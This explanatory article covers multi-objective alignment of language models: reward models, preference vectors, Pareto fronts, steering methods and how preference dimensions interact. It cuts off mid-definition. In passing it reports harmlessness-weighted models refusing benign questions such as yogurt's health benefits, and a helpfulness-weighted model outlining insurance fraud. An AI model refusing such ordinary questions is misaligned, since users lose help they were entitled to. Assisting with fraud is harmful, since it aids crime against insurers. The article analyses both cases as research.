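# Interactions among preference dimensions when aligning generative models to multiple objectives

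## Preference dimensions, reward models and preference vectors

Multi-objective alignment means making a generative model satisfy several preferences at once. A chatbot may have to be helpful, harmless and funny, and different users want those qualities in different proportions. Most research concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each quality by which people judge the text is a *preference dimension*, or objective. Developers can train a separate model for each dimension, give each dimension its own parameters inside one model, or let all dimensions share the same parameters. The choice matters because the dimensions interact. Making a model more harmless may make it less helpful, and how much less may depend on the design. When a model's outputs miss the balance that a user asked for, some recent papers attribute the error to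 "feature entanglement", a mixing of the internal signals for different dimensions.

### One request, two rankings

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on a request for ways to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. When set entirely to helpfulness, the system described several methods, such as inflating the value of a claim. When set entirely to harmlessness, it refused, mentioned fines and jail, and suggested looking for legal ways to save money on insurance. Someone judging only helpfulness would prefer the first answer, since it does what the user asked, while someone judging only harmlessness would prefer the refusal.

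An overall verdict ("B is better") hides this disagreement, and nobody can tell from it how much B lost on helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore had annotators rank answers on the two qualities separately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) followed the same principle in a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference records. In some records the two judgements are separate, while in others the annotator had already traded one quality off against the other. Many experiments on multi-objective alignment use a 10,000-item version of this data.

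### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A *reward model* scores an answer on one preference dimension. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt x, with a mark on the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To get from pairs to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends on their rewards r:

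p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with one more layer on top, which outputs a single number.

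The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a harmlessness score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to that prompt. The size of a difference reflects how consistently the annotators chose. If they nearly always agree about harm but often disagree about helpfulness, the harmlessness rewards will be spread further apart than the helpfulness rewards, which complicates adding the two.

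Reward models can take the place of human judges. Lin and colleagues used two publicly available reward models as "oracles" to score every answer in their safety experiments, including the fraud example. This makes evaluation cheap and repeatable, but a good result means only that the answers scored well on those two models.

### The training objective and its solution

A language model π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer. To align it with a reward, developers start from a reference model π_ref and look for the π that maximises

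E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets its weight in the objective. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Song's April 2026 survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, still sets out the problem this way.

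With one reward, the best π has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that we divide the right-hand side by a constant Z(x), its sum over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. If we call the resulting distribution q, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q, so q is the optimum.

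Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the fraud request, where B is the refusal. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and on harmlessness A scores 0 and B scores 2. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the model refuses 65% of the time. With β = 0.5 it refuses 93% of the time, and with β = 4 it refuses 29% of the time. The reward multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(2/β), whatever the initial odds, so a strong tendency in the reference model can persist when the reward is modest.

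Real models have too many possible answers to compute Z(x) by summing over them all. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model to favour the better ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the closed form to write the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

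### Preference vectors and the Pareto front

With k dimensions there are k rewards, and a user's priorities take the form of a *preference vector* α = (α₁, …, α_k), whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The usual recipe replaces the single reward with the weighted sum α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k, and the closed form carries over unchanged. Suppose that A scores 1 on helpfulness and B scores 0. Keep the harmlessness scores at 0 and 2, the reference model at 80/20, and β at 1:

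| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Weighted reward of A | Weighted reward of B | Share of refusals (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 65% |

Equal weights do not produce equal shares, because the reference model's leaning toward A and the scale of the rewards also matter. The harmlessness gap is twice as wide, so the two rewards cancel when helpfulness has two-thirds of the weight rather than half. Scale seems to matter in practice as well. In an experiment on the same two dimensions in *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) used coefficients of up to 5 for harmlessness but only up to 1 for helpfulness, which suggests that the raw weights were not comparable.

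The weighted sum assumes that human preferences combine linearly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) concede in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that this may not be true. For example, a user who wants the most helpful answer that meets a minimum standard of safety is not adding up weighted scores.

To compare outcomes without choosing weights, researchers borrow the idea of dominance from economics and engineering. One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Outcomes that nothing dominates are Pareto-optimal, and their scores together make up the *Pareto front*. If answers are scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness), A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 2) do not dominate each other. An answer C that declines to help with fraud but explains how to document a genuine claim might score (0.5, 2). C would then dominate B, so B would no longer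 be on the front, but A would remain. Two objectives can therefore conflict on the front even though answers off the front can be improved on both. Lin and colleagues got something like C when they weighted the two objectives equally. The answer advised the user to keep all claims accurate and documented and to take legal advice when in doubt, though it opened by offering ways to reduce the risk of getting caught.

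If all the weights are positive, any solution that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a solution that dominated it would have a higher sum. Sweeping α across its range therefore traces out points on the front. Strictly, closeness to the reference model is another objective here, and Zhou and colleagues plot it as one. Papers in this field compare methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the objective space a front dominates, and by mean inner product, which is higher when the dimensions the user weighted most receive high rewards.

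### Why nobody wants to retrain for every vector

The direct way to serve many users is to train a separate model on the weighted sum for each preference vector. Zhou and colleagues found that training one such model with multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback took 13.8 GPU-hours on a safety task and 34.0 on long-form question answering. Their extension of DPO reduced these times to 4.0 and 9.4 GPU-hours, but it still trains one model per vector. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors for two dimensions, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. At 13.8 GPU-hours per model, training them all would take roughly 150, 910 and 13,800 GPU-hours.

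Using 150 GPU-hours is manageable for two dimensions and a small model, but retraining becomes harder to justify with more dimensions and larger models. Xu and colleagues left the retraining methods out of their comparison on a 65-billion-parameter model because they lacked the resources to train it. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) add that users differ and their preferences shift over time, so a fixed list of vectors soon becomes inadequate. These problems motivate methods that train once and take α as an input at inference time.

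### Steering a frozen model

The closed form suggests one such method, which keeps the language model fixed as a *frozen base model* π_base and multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) during generation. This requires a score at every token, but an ordinary reward model scores complete answers. Its scores for partial answers are unreliable because it was trained only on complete ones. Finishing the answer for every candidate token and scoring the result is slow. Xu and colleagues timed a method of this kind at 130.5 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 7.3 seconds for their own.

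Their solution is the *autoregressive reward model* (ARM), which defines the reward of an answer as a sum of token log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the tokens before it, and π_r is a second network with the architecture of an ordinary language model. It learns from the same preference pairs as a standard reward model, with essentially the same loss. In principle, restricting rewards to log-probabilities does not limit which preferences between answers an ARM can represent. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x, z)), where z runs over all possible answers, from any reward r gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt x, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not change. This proof covers only what an ARM can represent, and experiments are needed to determine how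 much of that a 7-billion-parameter network learns from 10,000 pairs.

To choose the next token, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities:

π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) · π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)^(1/β)

Suppose the base model, about to answer the fraud request, gives probability 0.8 to "There" (as in "There are several ways") and 0.2 to "You" (as in "You should not"). A harmlessness ARM gives the same words 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and after rescaling, "You" has a 69% chance of opening the answer. This procedure rescales at every token, whereas the closed form rescales once over whole answers, so the two generally do not match exactly. With several dimensions, one option is to multiply the base model's probabilities by those of one ARM per dimension, each raised to the power α_i/β.

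This kind of steering can work about as well as training. With GPT-4 as the judge, Xu and colleagues found that a steered 7-billion-parameter model won 48% of comparisons against a DPO-trained one and lost 45%. A 7-billion-parameter ARM steering a 70-billion-parameter model also recovered more than 70% of the improvement that the larger model gained from DPO training. These models are small and old by current standards, but much of the field still relies on them. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, with the 10,000-item safety dataset, although its other experiments use the newer Qwen3-8B-Base.

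Training an ARM does not require updating billions of weights either. The standard shortcut is the *low-rank adapter*, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It keeps an m × n weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two smaller matrices, which are the only parts trained. B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is a small number called the adapter's rank. Together, A and B hold r × (m + n) numbers, while W₀ holds m × n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, there are 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and run the result at the original speed.

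Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each adapted version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions, including the shared base model, fit into about 354 gigabytes. Adapters therefore solve most of the storage problem of keeping one model per preference vector. They also reduce the resources each training run needs, but not the number of runs. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues report 4.59 million trainable parameters in total for three separate ARMs covering helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and 1.53 million for a single ARM that serves all three.

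## What it means for preferences to interact

One ARM that serves three dimensions takes less compute than three separate ones, but how much performance it loses by sharing parameters depends on how the dimensions interact. Researchers use words such as "conflict" and "trade-off" for at least four different relations, and they sometimes support a claim about one with evidence about another.

| Sense | Definition | Test |
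|---|---|---|
| Association | Across a given set of outputs, scores on two dimensions rise or fall together | Score the same outputs on both dimensions and compare the rankings |
| Trade-off | On the Pareto front, a gain on one dimension requires a loss on the other | Optimise for many different weightings and see whether the best results spread out |
| Interference | Changing a model for one objective changes its score on another | Score a model on both dimensions before and after training it for one of them |
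| Non-additive value | The worth of one quality depends on the level of another | Offer a person gambles that combine the same levels in different ways |

Association is a property of a set of outputs, a trade-off is a limit on what a model could achieve, interference is an effect of a training procedure, and non-additive value is a property of a person's preferences. Each can therefore occur without the others.

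### Association between scores

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how closely the scores from six pairs of reward models were associated while testing MAESTRO, a method that trains one model on whichever preference vectors it currently serves worst. They collected answers from a Llama-2-7B model not yet optimised for any of the objectives. They scored each answer with both reward models in a pair and counted how often the two ranked two answers in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree on 50% of answer pairs. They also computed the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

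| Task | Dimensions | Pairs ordered the same way | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summarisation | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
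| Summarisation | Summary quality (a different scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed about nearly three pairs in four, far more than the half expected by chance. The result was almost the same on HH-RLHF, which contains many innocent questions, as on BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful. On summarisation, the quality and faithfulness scorers were much closer to independent. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives −0.48 for harmlessness and helpfulness and −0.13 for summary quality and faithfulness.

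These figures depend on the particular scorers used as well as the qualities they are meant to measure. The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers are versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and human judges might disagree less about the same answers. Lee and colleagues also define agreement over pairs of responses without specifying that both answer the same prompt. Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so any pairs that cross prompts may add disagreement caused by differences between the prompts.

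### How length and halo create associations

Two scores can be correlated, positively or negatively, because both depend on a third factor. For humour and helpfulness, length is a likely one. The humour scorer in the MAESTRO experiments gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long expository ones, while the instructions to the model describe a helpful answer as thorough and full of facts and details. A long answer would therefore tend to score higher on helpfulness and lower on humour, whether or not it was funny. The published correlations of −0.35 to −0.43 do not control for length, so it is unclear how strong the relationship would be if they did.

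Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, tried to take length out of the scores. Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses the final internal state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives the ratings non-negative weights that sum to one. Most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have carried this bias into the final score. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each rating r_i before applying the weights:

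r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

The coefficient λ_i was chosen so that the adjusted rating, r_i − λ_i r_verbose, had a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with ratings on several qualities. The calculation is simpler with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. In that case, λ_i is the covariance of r_i and r_verbose divided by the variance of r_verbose, which is the slope of the line that best predicts the rating from verbosity. Suppose three answers have verbosity scores of 1, 2 and 3 and helpfulness scores of 2, 3 and 7. The slope is 2.5, so the adjusted helpfulness scores are −0.5, −2 and −0.5. The longest answer scored 5 points higher than the shortest before the adjustment, and the two are tied after it.

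The length correction is appropriate if the long answer scored higher because of padding. If the question needed a long explanation, the correction has removed credit for some real helpfulness, and a correlation is not enough to tell which case applies. The correction also guarantees zero correlation only on UltraFeedback, so the correlation may not be zero on other prompts. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues built it from, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the length correction from the effects of the separate ratings and the gate.

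The people or models doing the scoring can also create an association between scores. Psychologists call a rater's tendency to let a general impression colour the scores for separate qualities the *halo effect*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its language-model judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looked for a related problem by altering texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and concluded that language models confuse the criteria when they score text.

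Halo is hard to measure because a good essay is usually good in several ways at once, so correlated scores alone do not prove that a judge has mixed the qualities up. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. He fitted a statistical model that accounted for the quality of each essay, the difficulty of each competency and the severity of each judge, then looked for correlations in what remained. Scores that a judge produced in a single call reflected a common impression, and requesting each score in a separate call halved the effect. The planned comparison with trained human raters suggested that the models had at least as much halo as people, but a check that compared both on the same scoring instrument found no credible difference. This is a single-author preprint, and the test with separate calls was an addition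 to the registered plan. Still, the result supports requesting each score separately when using models to label preferences.

The halo effect pushes a judge's scores for different qualities closer together, so it is a poor explanation for the disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness rewards in dialogue. It is more likely to hide disagreement. If one judge rates both qualities at once, a pleasant refusal may get a higher helpfulness score than it deserves, which would make the two dimensions look more compatible than they are.

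### Trade-offs on the Pareto front

Lee and colleagues infer from the negative correlations in dialogue that improving one objective usually worsens the other. But the sign of a correlation doesn't settle whether there is a trade-off. Suppose a model's usual answers score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two objectives, which gives a correlation of −1. If training could get the model to write an answer that scores (4, 4), that answer would beat the others on both objectives and there would be no trade-off. Now suppose the possible answers score (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 5). The two objectives rank nine of the ten pairs of answers the same way, but anyone who wants the best answer still has to choose between (5, 4) and (4, 5).

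Trade-offs can exist even when two dimensions are independent. If n answers have independent scores on the two dimensions, the expected number that no other answer dominates is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 answers, this leaves about 7.5 on average, and choosing among them means giving up some of one dimension to gain on the other.

To test for a trade-off, researchers need to optimise for different weightings and see what changes. Lee and colleagues did this for faithfulness and the alternative summary scorer. MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries whatever the weights. Even training a separate model for each preference vector spread the results out only slightly. In dialogue, the answers changed much more as the weights changed. In these experiments, the correlations gave a reasonable idea of where trade-offs would appear. But the evidence comes from only two kinds of task, which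 differ in many other ways.

Such experiments also find only the front that a particular method can reach. On the dialogue tasks, several methods that started from the same base model reached noticeably different fronts. Some of the apparent trade-off with harmlessness under a weak method is therefore due to the method, since a better one can improve both scores.

One of the MAESTRO examples shows how hard a trade-off can be to recognise by eye. The user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses to answer. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists small game and adds elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gives a shorter list and advises the user to check local laws and get a licence. The refusal is clearly less helpful than the longer list, but whether the equal-weights answer is also less helpful depends on how much the judge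 values the animals it leaves out.

### Interference from training

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of interference in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. They compared the results of training Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one reward at a time. The normalised helpfulness score was 0.76 after training for helpfulness, but −0.81 after training for humour and −0.79 after training for harmlessness. The harmlessness score was 0.42 after training for harmlessness, but −0.23 after training for helpfulness and −0.40 after training for humour. The comparison omits the untrained model, so it shows how much the choice of target matters but not exactly how far each score fell.

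Preference dimensions can interfere with each other even when a request involves no trade-off between them. In the HH-RLHF experiments, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness scorer used in training gave these refusals high scores. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training, the new harmlessness scorer gave the refusals lower scores, and results at the harmlessness end of the front were worse on both dimensions. Since a plain answer about yogurt is both helpful and harmless, the loss came from training against a faulty scorer rather than from a conflict between the two dimensions.

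A trade-off can also exist without interference. Someone choosing between two finished answers, one more helpful and one safer, faces a trade-off even though no training is involved. Interference can be beneficial, for example if training a model to be more accurate also makes it more helpful.

### When the worth of one quality depends on another

Association, trade-offs and interference all concern scores, whereas non-additive value concerns what those scores are worth to someone. For example, clear writing is worth more in an accurate answer than in an inaccurate one, where it may make the error more convincing.

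Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with options that have several qualities, offers a precise test. Fishburn in the 1960s, and Keeney and Raiffa in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), studied when a person's overall utility is a sum with one term for each quality. The condition is *additive independence*: the person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each quality, and never on how the levels combine. For two qualities, take any levels a and a′ of the first and b and b′ of the second. The person must be indifferent between these two coin flips:

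- a 50% chance of (a, b) and a 50% chance of (a′, b′)
- a 50% chance of (a, b′) and a 50% chance of (a′, b)

A fair coin flip between (a, b) and (a′, b′) gives the same chance of each individual level as one between (a, b′) and (a′, b). If a person is indifferent between the two flips whatever the levels, her utility u satisfies u(a, b) + u(a′, b′) = u(a, b′) + u(a′, b). Fixing a′ and b′ at starting levels a₀ and b₀, and setting u(a₀, b₀) to zero, gives u(a, b) = u(a, b₀) + u(a₀, b), the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b. Conversely, any utility of this form makes the two flips equally good.

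A user might judge an answer by the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores, perhaps because an answer is useless to her unless it is both helpful and safe. A coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) has an average value of 5 for her, while a flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) always gives her 1. She strongly prefers the first flip, so her values fail the test.

Suppose now that only three answers are possible, and that they score (9, 1), (5, 4) and (1, 9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The user wants (5, 4), because its lower score is 4 and the lower score of each alternative is 1. No other answer dominates it, so it is on the Pareto front. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are:

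| Answer | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1 + 8w |
| (5, 4) | 4 + w |
| (1, 9) | 9 − 8w |

For (5, 4) to match or beat (9, 1), w can be at most 3/7, or about 0.43. For it to match or beat (1, 9), w must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. No weight meets both conditions, so no preference vector makes the answer the user wants the top choice.

Suppose the reference model gives the answers (9, 1), (1, 9) and (5, 4) equally often. Aligning it to any weighted sum of the rewards makes the user's favourite, (5, 4), rarer, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The average weighted reward of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is 5 whatever the weights, while (5, 4) never gets more than 5. Because the closed-form solution exponentiates the rewards, it gives (5, 4) less than a third of the time for every choice of w and β. With equal weights and β = 1, its share is 23%.

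The reason is that (5, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extreme answers, whose midpoint is (5, 5). Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums find only the "supported" part of the front, which excludes points like this one. In theory, the problem goes away if a model can mix strategies at random, because giving each extreme answer half the time produces average scores of (5, 5), which dominate (5, 4). This average does not help the user, who still receives an answer that scores 1 on one of the two dimensions every time.

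Non-additive value is different from value that is merely non-linear. Another user might judge answers by the product of their scores. The products here are 9, 20 and 9, so he also wants (5, 4), and a weighted sum of the original scores would not select it. But replacing each score with its logarithm turns the product into a sum, and equal weights then select the right answer. This works when he chooses among outcomes that are certain, though not necessarily when he chooses among gambles. For the user who cares about the lower score, no such rescaling works in general. She is indifferent between (4, 4) and (4, 9), so harmlessness scores of 4 and 9 must have the same rescaled value, yet she prefers (9, 9) to (9, 4), so they must have different ones.

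If an answer scoring (9, 9) were available, she would face no trade-off and any weights would rank it first, but her values would still be non-additive. Someone who cares only about the total of the two scores has additive values and still faces a trade-off between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

### Minimum thresholds on secondary objectives

One way to handle non-additive value is to set minimum standards instead of weights. Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that users can express their priorities as weights at all, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. Their method, MOPO, maximises a primary objective while keeping each secondary objective above a threshold. It works with win rates rather than rewards. Let p be the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer on the primary objective, and let q_k be the same chance on secondary objective k. MOPO then aims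 to

maximise E[p] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[q_k] ≥ b_k for every k

Here b_k is the threshold for objective k, and τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did earlier. MOPO attaches a multiplier λ_k to each threshold and reweights the probability of each of the reference model's answers in proportion to exp((p + Σ_k λ_k q_k)/τ), where p and q_k are now the win rates of that individual answer. λ_k increases when the model is below threshold k and decreases when it is above. Win rates estimated from a limited dataset may be too high, so MOPO applies the thresholds to a cautious lower estimate.

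In the three-answer example, a threshold can select (5, 4), which weights cannot. If harmlessness must be at least 4, (9, 1) is ruled out, and (5, 4) is the more helpful of the two remaining answers. But this works only if the threshold applies to every answer, and MOPO's thresholds apply to averages over prompts and answers. If we ignore the KL penalty and apply the threshold directly to the scores, a model that gives (9, 1) five times in eight and (1, 9) three times in eight meets the threshold, with average scores of (6, 4). It is also more helpful on average than a model that always gives (5, 4), so MOPO's objective favours it, even though it never gives the answer the user wants.

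The formula with the multipliers has the same limitation. Its exponent is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the primary objective and λ on the secondary. With the example's scores, (5, 4) could win only if λ were at least 4/3 and at most 4/5, which is impossible. Converting the scores to Bradley-Terry win rates, with comparison answers drawn with equal probability from the three, changes these limits to about 1.08 and 0.95, but still no λ works. MOPO learns its weights from the thresholds, so users do not have to supply them, but it still combines the objectives as a weighted sum.

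Agnihotri and colleagues motivate their method, MOPO, with a toy problem in which the prompt and the answer are both numbers between 0 and 1. Constrained optimisation came close to the true Pareto front, while DPO on weighted rewards missed large parts of it. However, the toy problem constrains the answer at each prompt, which is stricter than MOPO's constraint on the average.

Thresholds also require someone to choose which objective is primary and how much of each secondary objective is enough. Once the model meets the thresholds, further gains on the secondary objectives don't count. The practical version of MOPO treats the right thresholds as unknown and periodically resets them to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. This protects against large declines in the secondary objectives during training, but it is not the same as enforcing a user's own safety standard.

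In a test on Zephyr-7b-beta with all three dialogue objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. Lin and colleagues' PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. Neither result dominates the other, because MOPO scored higher on the first two dimensions but lower on harmlessness. These scores are averages, so they don't measure how often individual answers fell below an acceptable level.

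### Weights that depend on the prompt

Another response keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights vary with the prompt. Safety matters more in a question about explosives than in a request for help with algebra, so ArmoRM's gate already adjusts its weights to the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, apply the idea to training a language model. They train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt, then use them to combine the rewards.

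The network needs examples of good weights, and preference datasets do not contain any. Liu and colleagues take the answer that the annotator preferred, score it with every reward model, and convert the scores r₁, …, r_K into target weights:

w_k = exp(r_k/T) / Σ_j exp(r_j/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it balanced different qualities well, so its scores should show which qualities matter for that prompt.

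Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with four rewards, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Using predicted weights instead of equal weights raised the win rate from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another model compares answers to difficult requests, and from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark. Training with a single reward, which does not separate the objectives, reached 55.3% on Arena-Hard and 39.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so equal weights did worse than a single reward on Arena-Hard. The benchmarks measure general answer quality, so these results are good evidence against using equal weights for every prompt, but they do not show whether the predicted weights match a particular user's priorities.

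Liu and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that prompt-specific weights leave a smaller gap from the best possible model than fixed weights do. As printed, however, the theorem gives only lower bounds on these gaps. The bound for fixed weights stays above zero, while the bound for prompt-specific weights shrinks toward zero as the training data grow. A gap can be large even when its lower bound is zero, so the theorem does not establish the advantage, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

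The target weights depend on the questionable assumption that a high score on a quality means the quality is important. Almost any answer about yogurt is harmless, so the preferred one will probably score well on harmlessness even if harmlessness played no part in the annotator's choice. In the three-answer example, if the annotator prefers (5, 4) and T = 1, the target weights are 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.27 for harmlessness. With these weights, (9, 1) gets 6.85, (5, 4) gets 4.73 and (1, 9) gets 3.15. The system therefore selects (9, 1), which the user considers nearly worthless, even though it learned from the right answer.

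The method also assumes that scores from different reward models are comparable. Suppose the harmlessness model adds 3 to all its scores. It still ranks answers in the same order, but the preferred answer now scores (5, 7), and the target weights become 0.12 and 0.88. The top choice switches from (9, 1) to (1, 9). ArmoRM's gate avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues train it on the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to both cancels out.

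ArmoRM and Preference Orchestrator both use a network that sets the weights from the prompt alone. Every answer to a given prompt therefore gets the same weights, so neither method can make (5, 4) the top choice. The weight on harmlessness can vary with the question, but not with how helpful the answer already is. The user who judges an answer by its lower score needs weights that vary with the answer, because she in effect gives all the weight to harmlessness in (9, 1) and all of it to helpfulness in (1, 9).

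## Preference misalignment and how it is measured

Most of these systems let users state their priorities only as a preference vector, which may be a crude summary of what they want. *Preference misalignment* is a mismatch between the trade-off a user asked for and the one the output shows. For example, if a user who puts 90% of the weight on helpfulness gets the same refusal as one who puts 90% on harmlessness, the output has probably failed the first user.

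Preference misalignment is different from low quality. A weak model may shift from vague help to clumsy refusals exactly as the preference weights change, and a strong model may give every user the same excellent answer. The term is also much narrower than "misalignment" in AI safety, which usually means that a system pursues harmful or unintended aims. When PARM explained how to commit insurance fraud, it was following its preference vector, so the answer was harmful but not misaligned in the narrower sense. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses *controllability* for a model's ability to vary its behaviour systematically with a user's stated preferences, and keeps "alignment" for training toward one fixed preference.

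### Exchange rates or proportions

Whether an output follows the weights depends on what the weights mean. They could be exchange rates, in which case the best output is the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. A user with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness would then accept a loss of 3 points of harmlessness for a gain of 2 points of helpfulness. The weights could also be proportions, in which case this user's helpfulness and harmlessness scores should be in a ratio of about 6 to 4.

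Treating preference weights as exchange rates can lead to very different behavior from treating them as proportions. He et al. tested their method, MOC, in a small simulation where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. One objective dominated the results of agents trained on weighted sums, with wood weights from 0.1 to 0.9, while MOC stayed close to the requested proportions. Suppose that each of ten hours yields either one fish or one piece of wood, and that wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4. Ten pieces of wood are worth 6, while six pieces of wood and four fish are worth only 5.2. Gathering only wood is therefore the best choice if the weights are exchange rates, but it is far from the six-to-four split requested if they are proportions.

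MOC measures the mismatch as the mean squared error between the average rewards and the preference vector. This error can be higher for an outcome that is better on every objective. For weights of (0.5, 0.5), rewards of (0.9, 0.9) have an error of 0.16, while rewards of (0.5, 0.5) have none. MOC's training therefore combines the error with the usual weighted sum of rewards and ignores errors below a threshold. The error also makes sense only if the rewards are on roughly the same scale as the weights, which raw rewards rarely are.

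### Hypervolume and mean inner product

Lin and colleagues' PARM paper and its successors report two other numbers. Let q(α) be a model's average scores on the test prompts when the user asks for α, and let S be the set of these outcomes for all N preference vectors in the test. *Hypervolume* (HV) is

HV_z(S) = volume of the union of the boxes that stretch from z to each q in S

Here z is a reference point, normally one that is worse than the outcomes on every objective. *Mean inner product* (MIP) is

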